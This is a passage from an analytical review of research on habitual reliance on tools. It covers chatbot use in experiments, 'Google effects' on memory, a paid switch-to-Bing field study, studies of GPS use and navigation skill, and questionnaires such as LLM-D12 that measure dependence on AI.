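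Yu and colleagues asked whether people would prefer to do each task alone or with an AI model, and this sample chose AI for 33% of the tasks. A different sample of 498 people then did the tasks with a chatbot on the page and used it for 47% of them. On easy tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%. For example, almost nobody said they would want AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% of the people given that task used the chatbot.

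One group stated a preference and another group acted, so nobody estimated their own use. A person may prefer to do their own sums and still type one into a chatbot just below the answer box. One participant explained, "I used AI because it was there." Someone who did this might still report it accurately if asked. The researchers also counted any prompt as use, including those written out of curiosity or to check an answer the person already had.

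Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure individuals' awareness. They used separate samples because people who have just stated a preference may feel obliged to stick to it. Their result shows that a preference stated in the abstract poorly predicts how often people will consult AI when it is available. It is not evidence of tacit reliance, which would require that users consulted the AI without deciding to at the time.

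A better test would ask people afterwards how often they had used the chatbot and compare their answers with the logs. They would probably remember after four tasks, but might not after a week of office work.

In the study by Yu and colleagues, 17.5% of participants used AI on all four tasks, and 20.7% never used it. When the researchers left out both groups, use still exceeded the stated preference, but the gap was no longer larger for easy tasks than for harder ones. They suggest that "mindless" use by the people who always consulted AI may have contributed to the difference. That is possible, but a person can also use AI on all four tasks because she decided to at the start.

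### Does searching weaken memory?

The best-known claim about search engines is that they weaken memory. It comes largely from *Google effects on memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011), which concluded from four studies that difficult questions make people think of computers, and that people remember less of what they expect to be able to look up.

In *How to Make the Internet a More Effective Learning Tool*, Giebl (2023) describes an experiment in which participants answered sets of trivia questions and then named the colour in which various words appeared. A word that is already on a person's mind is harder to ignore, so naming its colour takes longer. Participants were slower to name the colour of words such as "Google" and "browser" than of words such as "piano" and "hammer". If difficult questions bring web search to mind, then not knowing something would be a cue to search.

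Two attempts to replicate this result, both part of a large replication project published in 2018, failed. Sparrow objected to their design. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”* (Hesselmann, 2020) then reported a closer replication, which was inconclusive. Even a clear success would have shown only that people think of computers when they don't know something, which doesn't mean they go on to use them.

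The failed replications did not test the claim about remembering. In the experiments behind that claim, participants read statements, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain, and researchers told them whether they could look the statements up later. Johnson reports in *Google Memory* that people were 40% more likely to remember the information when they expected to have no later access. But the philosopher Richard Heersmink points out in *Claims that the Internet damages our memory and cognition may be unfounded* (LSE Business Review, 2017) that the statements were in folders on a laboratory computer, and nobody used Google. Ott and Tillman's *The Effect of Search Engine Availability on Semantic Memory Processes* (2017) used an online procedure closer to real internet use, and its results raised doubts about the effect.

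*Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024), a meta-analysis with the same main title as the 2011 paper, combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles and found a moderate average effect. The comparisons covered very different outcomes, including brain activity, confidence in one's own memory, and reading comprehension on screen and on paper. Individual effects ranged from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations. An average across such different outcomes can't show whether looking things up makes people worse at remembering them.

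Gong and Yang also describe a 2017 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which participants received brief training in internet search. Afterwards, they felt a greater impulse to use a search engine when they met a question they couldn't answer. Habits work through such impulses, so this comes closer to measuring habit than tests of recall or colour naming do. The experiment doesn't show whether the impulse would last a week after the training.

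The carry-over in Storm's experiments does not depend on the claim that search weakens recall, because people could search more and more without any loss of memory.

### Mistaking access for knowledge

Searching seems to change what people believe about their own knowledge. Fisher, Goddu and Keil reported in 2015 that using the internet to find explanations inflates people's estimates of what they know themselves. Ward's *One with the Cloud* (2013) had explored the same idea in two pilot studies and six experiments.

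PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* describes one of Ward's experiments. Some participants answered questions with Google and others without it. A third group also worked without Google, but Ward falsely told them they had got eight out of ten right. The Google users were as confident in their memory as the people who believed the false score.

Storm suggests that people mistake the ease of getting an answer for a sign that they know it. This could lead them to skip the study they need. Giebl found that people who tried to answer a question before googling it remembered the answer better later. Shortening that attempt therefore reduces learning, even when the search takes only seconds and gives the right answer.

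The illusion means that users may credit themselves with knowledge a tool supplied, even when they remember consulting it. A student may remember asking a chatbot about the causes of the First World War and wrongly believe that she could now explain them unaided. On a questionnaire, she can correctly report how often she uses AI, but she will probably underestimate how much she needs it.

The illusion also doesn't explain why one search leads to another. If anything, people who think they know more should search less.

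### Paying people to switch search engines

People may also keep using a tool because they never reconsider it. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that tested this with American desktop users, 96% of whom used Google at the start. A browser extension recorded their searches for two months, and 1,461 people stayed to the end.

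The researchers asked one group which search engine they wanted as their default and showed them how to set it. Only 1.2% of Google users chose Bing. Most preferred Google, or at least thought they did, so they were not staying with it merely because they hadn't taken the time to switch.

Another group was offered money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks, after which they had to choose again. Of those who switched for $10, 33% kept Bing. In a later survey of people who had kept it, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it.

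A third group received $10 to make Bing their default for only two days, with no further instructions. Among those who did so, Bing still had 46% of searches after two months, compared with 35% among people who had accepted the two-week offer and then had to choose. A likely explanation for the difference is that nobody had made the two-day group choose. They had been required to use Bing for less time, so they are unlikely to have simply grown fonder of it. In the exit survey, 42% of those who had kept Bing said they had forgotten to change back or that doing so was too much effort, while 38% said they preferred it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of users are persistently inattentive, meaning they keep their default whatever they would prefer.

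A person who types her questions into the address bar, as she always has, now gets Bing. Only the result of her action has changed, so her use of Bing is not quite a habit. If a phone maker replaced its search box with a chatbot, millions of people could similarly come to rely on AI by default, like the employee whose mail program summarises every message.

The experiment is also a limited guide to AI use, because Allcott and colleagues studied how participants chose between two search engines but not whether they needed to search at all. Its design is still useful, since requiring people to make a fresh choice separates those who want a tool from those who have just left it switched on.

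### Habit, mental set or changed belief

The carry-over in the Google and chatbot experiments could be an early habit, but two tasks give very little time to form one. On the growth curve that researchers fit to daily habits, with a rate of 0.04 per repetition, two repetitions would close about 8% of the gap to the curve's ceiling. The tasks also varied, so people were not repeating the same response to the same question. They might instead have had an older habit, formed at home or at work, which the first two tasks triggered. Random assignment spreads such people evenly across the groups, but using the chatbot could still remind some of them of what they usually do.

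A mental set is perhaps the simplest explanation. People who have just solved a problem one way tend to keep using the same method without considering alternatives, which psychologists call the *Einstellung* effect. Storm thinks it also keeps people returning to the same websites and search terms. One participant in the chatbot experiment described something like it, saying they had used AI for both tasks "because I was already using the chatbot". Others said they had chosen AI to save time, which sounds more like a decision.

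Those answers fit the remaining explanation, that people had changed their minds about the tool. After using the chatbot, participants agreed less strongly that working alone was faster. For easy tasks, this made their beliefs less accurate, but the change wasn't unreasonable, because they had learned that the chatbot worked and hadn't done similar tasks alone in the same session for comparison. A bigger problem is that Yu and colleagues asked about speed after the optional tasks, so some people may have decided that AI was faster because they had just chosen it.

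Several changes to the experiment would help to separate these explanations:

| Change to the experiment | If it is habit | If it is a mental set | If it is a changed belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait a week before offering the optional tasks | Carry-over lasts if the habit was already strong | Carry-over fades | Carry-over lasts if people remember how the tool did |
| Offer the optional tasks in a different setting | Carry-over weakens | Carry-over probably weakens | Carry-over lasts |
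| Show people how long they take with and without AI | Use continues where AI is slower | Use may continue until something interrupts it | Use falls where AI is slower, if people care about time |
| Make people choose a method before each task | Use falls | Use falls | Use continues |

No single row is decisive. For instance, the predictions for habit and mental set are similar in the last two rows, and someone whose belief has changed might keep using a slower AI because it saves effort. A fuller test would vary how much AI help is worth and check whether people notice.

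Yu and colleagues measured use immediately after the first tasks and say that longer studies are needed. A longer study could follow office workers for two months and randomly require some of them to begin each day with a task that uses AI. If those workers then chose to consult AI more often later the same morning, the study would have reproduced the carry-over at work. If the extra consultations continued on days without the requirement and became more common over the weeks, a mental set would no longer be a good explanation. The workers might by then have formed a habit or found that the AI was worth using.

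## Satellite navigation: dependence and the sense of direction

Many drivers have used satellite navigation for years, long enough to form a habit and perhaps lose a skill. Their phones or cars work out their position from Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites, and an app, which people now also call "GPS", tells them where to turn. Researchers have asked whether people who depend on it are worse at finding their way without it, and the answer varies with how they measure dependence.

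### Hours, reliance and dependence

Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, measured GPS use in three ways. Interviewers estimated each driver's lifetime hours of GPS use by asking about a typical week and how it had changed over the years. Drivers reported on a seven-item reliance scale how often they used GPS in particular situations, such as taking a new route to a place they had already visited. They also reported how they felt without GPS on a 13-item dependence scale, with items such as "I feel anxious when driving without a GPS".

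These measures can give different results. A courier who delivers to new addresses all day will have thousands of hours of GPS use but may find her way home easily when her phone dies. Someone who drives once a month and panics without GPS will have few hours of use but would score high on dependence.

The dependence scale also includes an item about getting lost easily in new places without GPS. Anyone with a poor sense of direction will agree with it, whether or not GPS contributed to the problem. The scale is therefore bound to correlate with "sense of direction", which in this research usually means people's own rating of how well they find their way.

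*How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) asked 249 young adults in California how often they used GPS for four kinds of help. On a scale from 0 (never) to 2 (often or always), they averaged 1.21 for time and traffic estimates, 0.96 for turn-by-turn directions, 0.90 for looking over a route beforehand and 0.89 for finding places such as petrol stations on the way. People who felt dependent on GPS used all four more, especially turn-by-turn directions.

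### Routes the driver already knows

Almost anyone might want directions on an unfamiliar route, so using them there reveals little about the driver. A driver who follows directions on her way to work is getting help she could do without. Total hours of use combine the two cases, so use on familiar routes is a better sign of habit, for the same reason that googling easy questions is.

Most people do seem to adjust. In Topete and colleagues' study, reported use of every GPS function fell as routes became more familiar, and it fell about as much among people with a poor sense of direction as among people with a good one. If their reports are accurate, GPS use generally remains sensitive to need, as deliberate use should.

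Even on a familiar route, a driver may have a good reason to use GPS. Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses*, had 200 Italians keep a diary for ten days. In familiar places, their most common reason for using GPS was to find out how long the trip would take (13%), while only 5.8% of entries concerned being shown the route. The diaries did not correlate significantly with the same people's answers to a questionnaire about their GPS use, which is a reason not to rely on questionnaires alone.

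Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025), in *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, treated using GPS for a whole familiar journey as the most dependent kind of use. They studied 895 British drivers aged 65 and over, and 12% of the GPS users among them used it this way. These drivers did no worse than non-users on tests of orientation, and didn't rate their own orientation significantly lower. They also drove about 8,500 miles a year, compared with 5,500 for non-users. Many may have used GPS on familiar journeys to avoid traffic.

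A more useful question would be how often someone follows turn-by-turn directions on a route she could drive without them. Topete and colleagues asked about each kind of help in each situation, but compared navigation skill only with overall use of each kind.

### Fifty drivers in a maze

Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. The drivers navigated two computer mazes without GPS. In one, twelve paths led out from a central platform into a landscape with mountains, trees and pyramids. Drivers saw the paths two at a time and had to learn which of each pair led to a hidden object. The experimenters then paired the paths differently but left the objects where they were. Drivers who had learned that an object lay slightly to the right of the pyramids could still find it, while those who had learned to go left on seeing the pyramids would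 often go wrong.

Dahmani and Bohbot compare following GPS instructions to turning left at the sight of the pyramids, which is a habit-like response to a cue. They contrast this with spatial memory, which uses the positions of landmarks to build a mental map and relies on the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. The study included no brain scans, so it offers no direct evidence that GPS changes the hippocampus.

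The other maze had eight paths, four of them blocked at first. Drivers collected objects from the open paths, then had to find the remaining objects once all eight were open. Afterwards they explained how they had done it and drew a map from memory.

Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use noticed fewer landmarks (r = −0.26), drew poorer maps (−0.22) and were less accurate when they first saw the new pairs of paths (−0.22). They did not take significantly longer to learn either maze.

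These associations are weak. Lifetime hours explain 4% to 7% of the variation in each of the five scores with which they correlated significantly. Dahmani and Bohbot also used one-sided tests because they had predicted the direction of the effect. In a standard two-sided test with 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, and none of the five does. Across all three measures of GPS use, 9 of the 33 correlations with maze performance were significant. That is more than chance would usually produce, but any one of them is still quite uncertain.

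### Thirteen drivers, three years later

Dahmani and Bohbot had not planned a follow-up. When they invited everyone back about three years later, many had moved away or could not be reached, and 13 returned. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline in their maps (r = −0.52) and in their second attempt at the new pairs of paths (r = −0.68).

These correlations are much larger than the earlier ones, but a sample of 13 people is too small to show how large the effect is. The interval around −0.68 runs from −0.91 to −0.10, so the true association could be very strong or almost zero. One or two unusual drivers could produce much of the correlation. The results also fit poorly with the first round of testing, when more lifetime hours of GPS use were associated with worse performance on the first attempt at the new pairs, but not clearly on the second. In the follow-up,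 GPS use was related to change on the second attempt but not on the first (correlation 0.05).

Also, no one assigned the drivers to use more or less GPS. A person who took a demanding job in a new suburb might have used GPS more and also been more tired when she returned to the laboratory. The follow-up is a good reason to run a larger study. Dahmani and Bohbot warn against strong conclusions, although elsewhere in the paper they call the relationship "likely to be causal".

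### Did poor navigators choose GPS?

Dahmani and Bohbot base their case for causation on an argument against self-selection. If people used GPS because they were bad at finding their way, those with a poor sense of direction should have used it more, but self-rated sense of direction was unrelated to lifetime hours of GPS use (r = 0.07) and to the reliance scale (r = −0.01). Only the dependence scale correlated with it (r = −0.58), and they adjusted for sense of direction when they analysed that scale.

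The argument has some force, because people presumably choose GPS according to how good they think they are at navigating. But it holds only if the self-rating captures whatever might lead a poor navigator to GPS. A driver may use GPS because she was late twice last month, and still describe her sense of direction as fine. The rating was also a poor guide to performance in this study. Drivers who rated themselves highly learned the first maze faster, but then did worse on the new pairs of paths. In the other maze, the rating did not predict performance. *The relationship between object-based spatial ability and virtual navigation performance*, a study of 78 students, likewise found that good wayfinders did not necessarily rate their sense of direction as strong.

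The argument is weaker still in the follow-up, where the correlation between GPS use and change in sense of direction was 0.29, with an interval from −0.92 to 0.98. This interval is compatible with almost any relationship, including the one Dahmani and Bohbot wanted to exclude.

### What other studies found

Topete and colleagues had 61 of their participants learn the layout of a virtual campus, then point towards buildings they couldn't see and place them on a map. People who felt more dependent on GPS did worse (r = −0.34). The correlation with turn-by-turn use was −0.23 and not significant, and using GPS for route planning or traffic estimates was essentially unrelated to performance. The sample is too small to show that feeling dependent matters more than following directions.

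*Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger study, which tested 822 Americans with Sea Hero Quest, a phone game in which players study a map and then steer a boat to a series of buoys. Reliance on GPS was not significantly associated with how well they did. However, because players see a map first, the game may not detect a weakness in building a mental map from experience.

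Yan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Does global positioning system-based navigation dependency make your sense of direction poor?*, tracked the eye movements of 108 Chinese students. The students studied a building on a 3D street map for 15 seconds, then had 30 seconds to find it on a rotated overhead view. Those who scored higher on GPS dependence were not significantly slower or less accurate. They tended to fix their gaze on more points, but across the whole sample this association was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The association was clearer on city maps and among students who played video games for less than two hours a day.

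Yan and colleagues conclude that GPS dependency is associated with impaired spatial cognition. That seems too strong, since the GPS-dependent students found the building about as often and as quickly as the others. Perhaps they had to work harder, or just searched differently.

*GPS use and navigation ability*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Miola, Muffato and colleagues, reviewed 23 studies and pooled 18. People who used GPS more tended to have poorer knowledge of the environment (r = −0.18) and to rate their own sense of direction lower (r = −0.25). The estimated correlation with wayfinding was 0.07, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.41. The team judged about 69% of the studies to have a moderate or high risk of bias, and only two studies had measured people again months or years later.

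The figure of −0.18 also combines studies of different questions. Some tested what people remembered of a route after GPS had guided them along it. Others tested whether people who use GPS a lot are worse at learning places in general. A driver could do badly on the first kind of test without having lost any ability to navigate.

### Disuse, self-selection or missed learning

Suppose a woman moves to Leeds and follows GPS to work for a year. One morning her phone is dead and she gets lost. At least three explanations are possible.

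The first possible explanation is disuse: she stopped practising navigation, so her ability declined. If so, she should also now be slower to learn her way around a new town without GPS, and people randomly assigned to use GPS should get worse at navigating over time compared with people assigned to do without it.

The second is self-selection, meaning that she used GPS because she was always bad at finding her way, or thought she was. If so, her poor performance or low confidence should have come before the heavy use, and assigning people to use GPS should not change their ability. Topete and colleagues point out that disuse and self-selection could reinforce each other, with unconfident people practising less and so becoming worse.

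The third is that she never learned the route, because she didn't need to. Her ability is intact, so if she visited a new town without GPS, she would learn the streets as quickly as she would have a year earlier.

Some experiments support this third explanation. Dahmani and Bohbot describe one by Ishikawa and colleagues in which people walked six routes. Those using GPS were worse at drawing the routes and pointing back to the start than people an experimenter had previously guided along them. A single session is too short for a skill to fade, so the GPS users must have learned less. In an experiment by Münzer and colleagues, people with turn-by-turn guidance made fewer wrong turns than people with a map but learned less about the layout. But of the six experiments in the meta-analysis that compared what people learned with and without GPS, two found that GPS users learned less, two found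 no difference and two found that they did better on some measure. In one of the last two, people could still use GPS during the test.

Disuse or self-selection could explain Dahmani and Bohbot's results, but missed learning can't, since their mazes were new to everyone and nobody had GPS. Topete and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Ishikawa in which people with more accumulated use of in-car navigation found their way less efficiently, even after allowing for sense of direction and spatial aptitude. That favours disuse, but the navigation test had only three trials.

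The closest thing to a direct test of disuse is Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues' *Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses* (2018), in which 17 of 33 participants navigated with GPS glasses for three months. According to the meta-analysis, about three hours of use a week had no significant effect on wayfinding. But that is only about 40 hours in total, and a study this small could easily miss a modest decline.

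Self-selection probably explains a good part of the link between feeling dependent on GPS and having a poor sense of direction. Morrissey and colleagues found that older drivers who used GPS more often rated their own orientation lower but did no worse on the tests, which suggests that confidence affects who uses it. They also note that these drivers may have built up their skills before GPS became common. People probably fail to learn at least some of the routes they follow with GPS, but it is not yet known whether years of use erode the general ability to navigate.

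### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is to ask both how familiar a task is and what kind of help the person gets. For the analyst who pastes every client email into a chatbot, an email asking whether Thursday still suits her is like a familiar route, and having the chatbot write the whole reply is like following turn-by-turn directions. If she only asked whether Thursday was a public holiday in the client's country, that would be more like checking a traffic report, and it would be weak evidence of a habit even if she did it every day.

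Skill is harder to compare. Researchers can test navigation by taking GPS away and seeing whether people reach the goal. *Virtual navigation tested on a mobile app is predictive of real-world wayfinding* reports that performance in Sea Hero Quest predicts how well people find their way in real streets. The skills needed to find one's way around a town also change little from year to year. But navigation involves several skills. In the study of 78 students, people who were good at wayfinding were not necessarily good at keeping track of their position or remembering a maze.

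People use AI for far more tasks than they use satellite navigation for. An analyst may use the same chatbot to write emails, check a formula and summarise a contract, and she could lose one of these skills while keeping the others. No single test without the chatbot would cover all of them, and her total hours of use would not show which skill to test.

AI output also needs more judgement than most directions do. If GPS sends a driver the wrong way, she usually finds out when she fails to arrive, but an analyst may never learn that a chatbot misstated the terms of a contract unless she knows enough to notice. A researcher could test whether the analyst can still write an email herself by taking the chatbot away for a day. Testing whether she can still catch its mistakes would require leaving the chatbot in place and inserting known errors into its replies.

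## What questionnaires about AI use can and cannot show

The easiest way to find out whether people consult AI out of habit is to ask them. Researchers who study AI use could adapt a short scale of automaticity from psychology, but they have mostly written new questionnaires about dependence, reliance or loss of control. A high score on one of these may come from a habit, but it may also come from a heavy workload, a lack of confidence or long evenings talking to a companion chatbot.

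### What the items cover

LLM-D12, the dependency questionnaire by Yankouskaya and colleagues, has six items on depending on AI for tasks and decisions (instrumental dependency) and six on treating it as company (relationship dependency). *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (Hossain and Nawmi, 2026) presents the Generative AI Reliance Types Scale, whose 20 items cover how students write with AI. Most questions in the *PAUSE* self-check are about how often people did particular things in the last two weeks.

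The items below are paraphrases, sorted by what they come closest to measuring.

| Closest to measuring | Item | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Automaticity | I accept the AI's output by default, even where I could write the passage myself | Reliance Types Scale |
| Automaticity, in part | I sometimes lose track of how long I spend using it | LLM-D12 |
| Use without need | I turn to it for decisions that I could make myself with some effort | LLM-D12 |
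| Dependence | I am less confident in my decisions without it | LLM-D12 |
| Distress | I feel uneasy starting to write before I have consulted it | Reliance Types Scale |
| Frequency | How often did you do this in the last two weeks? | PAUSE |
| Planning | I decide in advance which sections to draft with it | Reliance Types Scale |
| Companionship | It makes me feel less alone | LLM-D12 |

Even the first item, about accepting AI drafts by default, is ambiguous, because a student may do this after deciding that they are good enough for a minor assignment. Neither LLM-D12 nor the Reliance Types Scale has an item about opening a chatbot before deciding to. The item about unease is the closest, but a student may feel uneasy because she thinks every time about whether to use one.

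Four of the six instrumental items in LLM-D12 concern decisions. The analyst who pastes every client email into a chatbot could honestly disagree with all four, because she uses it to write replies and makes her decisions herself. She would score low despite having a strong habit.

### LLM-D12 in Britain and Spain

Yankouskaya and colleagues tested 26 items on 526 British users and kept 12. The two kinds of dependency were distinct but closely related, with a correlation of about 0.71 between the underlying factors.

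Eight of the original items were worded in reverse, so that agreeing meant being less dependent. The researchers dropped seven of these, including items about performing just as well, or just as easily, without the AI. People whose other answers suggested dependence did not consistently answer these in the expected direction. Reverse wording often confuses people, but perhaps some users also didn't know how well they would manage alone. The remaining items measure how people feel without AI, but not whether they could do the work without it.

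The scale measures more than how often people use AI. Frequency, location, device, and whether people typed or spoke together explained only 16% of the variation in instrumental scores.

*Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) tested a translation on 386 people in Spain. Two factors again fitted the answers better than one, but the fit was not especially good. The model scored 0.10 on the root mean square error of approximation, a standard index of misfit, and the researchers had treated 0.08 as a poor fit when they planned the sample. They say that this index can exaggerate misfit in small models, and two other indices were acceptable.

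Instrumental scores can range from 6 to 36. Spanish participants who used AI several times a day averaged 18.0, and those who used it less than daily averaged 13.5. Both averages are below the midpoint of 21, so even very frequent users tended to disagree with the items. The true gap between the groups is probably larger, because people who rarely used AI could take part only if they felt dependent on it.

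### Planning is not the opposite of dependence

Hossain and Nawmi distinguish four types of reliance. Strategic reliance means planning one's use of AI ("Deliberate Use") and checking what it produces ("Critical Evaluation"). Instrumental reliance means giving AI limited tasks, such as rephrasing a sentence. Dependent reliance means giving it most of the work and accepting the result. Dialogic reliance means developing ideas through a long exchange with it.

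The "Deliberate Use" items here include setting objectives before each session and reserving blocks of time for AI, which is more elaborate than weighing whether to consult one. A student who plans on Monday to have a chatbot draft every section would score higher than one who stops briefly before each question and decides that it is worth asking.

Only one of the four items concerns holding back, by avoiding AI unless it serves the student's objectives. It was the weakest item on the whole scale, with a loading of 0.25, while the other 19 had loadings of at least 0.66. A loading shows how closely an item tracks the factor it is meant to measure. Hossain and Nawmi recommend replacing the item or rewording it to match the others. That would make the subscale more consistent but remove the only question about whether to use AI at all.

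The validation study included a review of the items by three faculty members, a survey of 382 undergraduates at one American university and interviews with 14 of them. A five-factor model fitted the survey answers better than the alternatives tested. Dependent reliance was almost unrelated to Critical Evaluation (r = −0.09) but positively correlated with Deliberate Use (r = 0.41). Students who planned their use more therefore also tended to accept more output by default, probably because students who barely use AI score low on both factors.

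Hossain and Nawmi considered strategic and dependent reliance conceptual opposites, so they predicted that these two would have the lowest correlation of any pair of types. They did, at 0.19, but true opposites should correlate negatively. The single figure also doesn't show the difference between the two parts of strategic reliance.

Some of the other correlations are hard to interpret. Strategic reliance correlated at 0.61 with AI literacy, which the students also reported themselves. Dependent reliance correlated at 0.64 with confidence in writing with AI, but the items on the benefits of AI all began "I use generative AI tools to", so anyone who used AI a lot had more reason to agree with them.

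The interviews are more revealing. Seven of the 14 students described handing over most of their work to AI, and all seven said they no longer did this. One had used AI for almost every assignment but stopped after realising that nothing was sinking in. Hossain and Nawmi suggest that students may have changed or been reluctant to admit current use. Another possibility is that people recognise this kind of reliance only after it ends, as would be expected if it was tacit.

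The interviewers told students which type their survey answers had put them in and asked whether it fitted, so the interviews were not an independent check on the survey. Hossain and Nawmi also had no records of what students did with AI. Apart from the faculty review, all their sources of evidence depend on students' descriptions of themselves.

### Adding a test

*PAUSE* adds two short tasks to its questions. In one, people read a paragraph about a research finding and choose its main flaw from four options, one of which is that the conclusion seems sound. The other gives them 90 seconds to think of uses for a common object.

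These tasks don't depend on people's awareness of their own behaviour, but what they reveal about AI use is unclear. Anyone who calls the flawed conclusion sound gets the maximum of four points for offloading on that item. A retired bus driver who has never used a chatbot could make this mistake because he never studied research methods. That part of the self-check has seven items, so this mistake alone would give him an offloading score of 14 out of 100. A task that people do without AI can at best measure their ability. To measure reliance, the tool would have to offer them AI advice, some of it wrong, and record what they did with it.

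The developer makes no claim that the self-check is a validated instrument or that it measures habit strength.

*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three correlations between people's ratings of their own AI literacy and their scores on objective tests. The pooled correlation was 0.055 (95% interval −0.047 to 0.156), so self-ratings accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in test scores. This estimate is shaky because all three correlations come from one research programme, and the largest study, which has 77% of the weight, reported a p-value that doesn't match its correlation. Still, none of the three correlations exceeded 0.21.

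This finding concerns AI literacy, not habit. Someone who misjudges how much she knows about AI might still rate her habits accurately, because that requires having noticed what she does rather than knowing what she doesn't know. The finding does weaken the case for the Reliance Types Scale, since a correlation with self-rated literacy may be weak evidence about actual literacy.

Self-reports sometimes predict performance. Verí also describes a 13-item scale by Lau and colleagues on critical thinking in AI use. People who scored higher verified claims in more ways and were more accurate in a fact-checking task with a chatbot. But checking takes effort, so people are likely to remember doing it, while they have less reason to remember an answer they didn't check.

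### Asking the same people again

A single survey can't show whether heavy use came before or after dependence. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed the same 114 adults in June 2024, August 2024 and August 2025. They measured people's motivation for using AI each time, but problematic use only in the last survey. Problematic use here means use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of their life.

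People with stronger overall motivation in August 2024 reported more problematic use a year later, by 0.37 points on a five-point scale for each standard deviation of motivation. The study did not measure problematic use earlier, so some of these people may already have had the problem when it began. Problematic use was also uncommon, with only seven people scoring above the midpoint of the scale.

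Using AI for emotional purposes explained more of the association between overall motivation and problematic use than frequency of use did. In separate analyses, using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for 60% of the association, frequency for 18%, and functional purposes, such as finishing tasks faster, for 13%. Functional purposes accounted for none of it in an analysis that included all the explanations together.

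Part of this result may come from the wording. Suh and colleagues took most of their items from a questionnaire that covers turning to a chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is itself an emotional purpose. They also left out an item about trying and failing to cut down, because another scale in their survey covered loss of control. That item would have been among the most useful for studying habit, since a habit can persist after a person intends to stop.

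Suh and colleagues warn of a "drift" towards emotional use, but they measured purpose only once, so they could not observe one.

Researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran a larger, 28-day randomised trial with 981 ChatGPT users, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day. According to the summary in *PAUSE*, people who used the chatbot more became lonelier and more emotionally dependent, and socialised less with other people. The researchers randomised the kind of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have chosen to talk to it more.

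The participants in the three-survey study had earlier taken part in a five-week experiment in 2024. The experimenters had 89 people use a chatbot for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others carried on as usual. Neither group became measurably more dependent, and a year later the groups did not clearly differ in dependence or problematic use. This suggests that some of the association in the larger trial reflects who chose to use the chatbot heavily. Ten minutes a day may also have been too little to have an effect, especially since the comparison group could use AI too.

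None of this shows whether people who consult AI at work form a habit. To find out, researchers would have to measure automaticity at the start and again later, while tracking how often people faced the same kind of task.

### Emotional dependence and habits at work

A widower who talks to a chatbot every night because the house is quiet may score high on relationship dependency and emotional purpose, yet he may decide to do it each evening and look forward to it all afternoon. The analyst tells her chatbot nothing about her life and would not miss its company, so she would score low on both. A company that screened its staff with either measure would learn little about who was sending emails without reading them first.

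Young adults who call themselves dependent on AI often seem to mean something closer to the analyst's case. Milton and colleagues compared the 74 participants who considered themselves dependent with the other 216. On a five-point scale, the dependent group's median answer was 5 for using AI to make life easier and 2 for using it to manage feelings. The other group's medians were 4 and 1. The dependent group also used AI more often, with a median of 5 against 3 on a seven-point scale.

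In their written accounts, participants associated dependence with constant use, saving effort and handing work over to AI. This may explain why people who felt dependent did not score as dependent on existing scales, which come largely from addiction research, but it doesn't show that their use was automatic.

### What other people notice

Some of Milton and colleagues' participants described a person they knew who seemed dependent on AI. Such bystanders could in principle notice what users miss. Suppose a programmer pastes each error message into a chatbot before reading it, but tells the colleague who shares his desk that he only asks when he is stuck. He may be sincere, because he remembers only the times he was stuck. His colleague has also seen him paste in an error message that plainly named the missing file.

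However, the colleague can't tell whether the programmer glanced at the message and decided in half a second that asking the AI would be quicker. She also doesn't see what he does at home, and if she disapproves of AI, she will probably remember his worst moments.

The study doesn't show whether bystanders notice more. The same themes appeared in accounts from people who felt dependent, people who knew someone dependent and people who fitted neither description. Milton and colleagues also didn't match bystanders with the people they described. A better study would ask both programmers how often that week the first one had consulted the chatbot before reading the error, then compare their answers with a recording of his screen.

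### Reporting what went unnoticed

A more basic objection to asking users is that they can't report what they never noticed, so a questionnaire will miss the most hidden cases of tacit reliance.

The usual defence of general habit scales is that people can report the consequences of actions they didn't notice, and this also applies to questionnaires about AI use. The analyst, for example, may find the chatbot open with a client's email already in it.

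The defence works only if people notice the consequences at a similar rate. Suppose the analyst opens the chatbot automatically 40 times in a week and later realises it a quarter of the time. A colleague does so 20 times and realises it half the time. Both would report ten occasions, although the analyst opened it automatically twice as often. A training course on mindful AI use could also raise people's scores by making them more observant, even while it weakened their habits.

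Consequences can also mislead. The chatbot may be open because the analyst left it open yesterday, or because she made a quick decision and forgot it. If she accepts an answer without reading it, she may find no sign of that later, since an email she sent unread looks the same in the sent folder as one she checked. She might discover what she had done only if the client wrote back to ask why she had used the wrong name. The reply to the objection is therefore stronger for habitual instigation than for habitual execution. It fails for the employee whose mail program summarises every message, if she doesn't know that an AI writes the summaries.

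If someone reports finding the chatbot open without having decided to open it, that is some evidence that she uses it automatically, but not reporting this is only weak evidence that she doesn't. Researchers could get better answers by asking sooner, for instance by showing the question "Did you decide to do this?" whenever she opens the chatbot. But a person who sees that question twenty times a day will probably start deciding, so asking it would change the behavior researchers are trying to measure.

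## What clicks, copying and checking reveal

The analyst who pastes every client email into a chatbot may not remember doing it, but software on her computer could record each step. Researchers have begun to collect such records, mostly to find out when people accept wrong answers.

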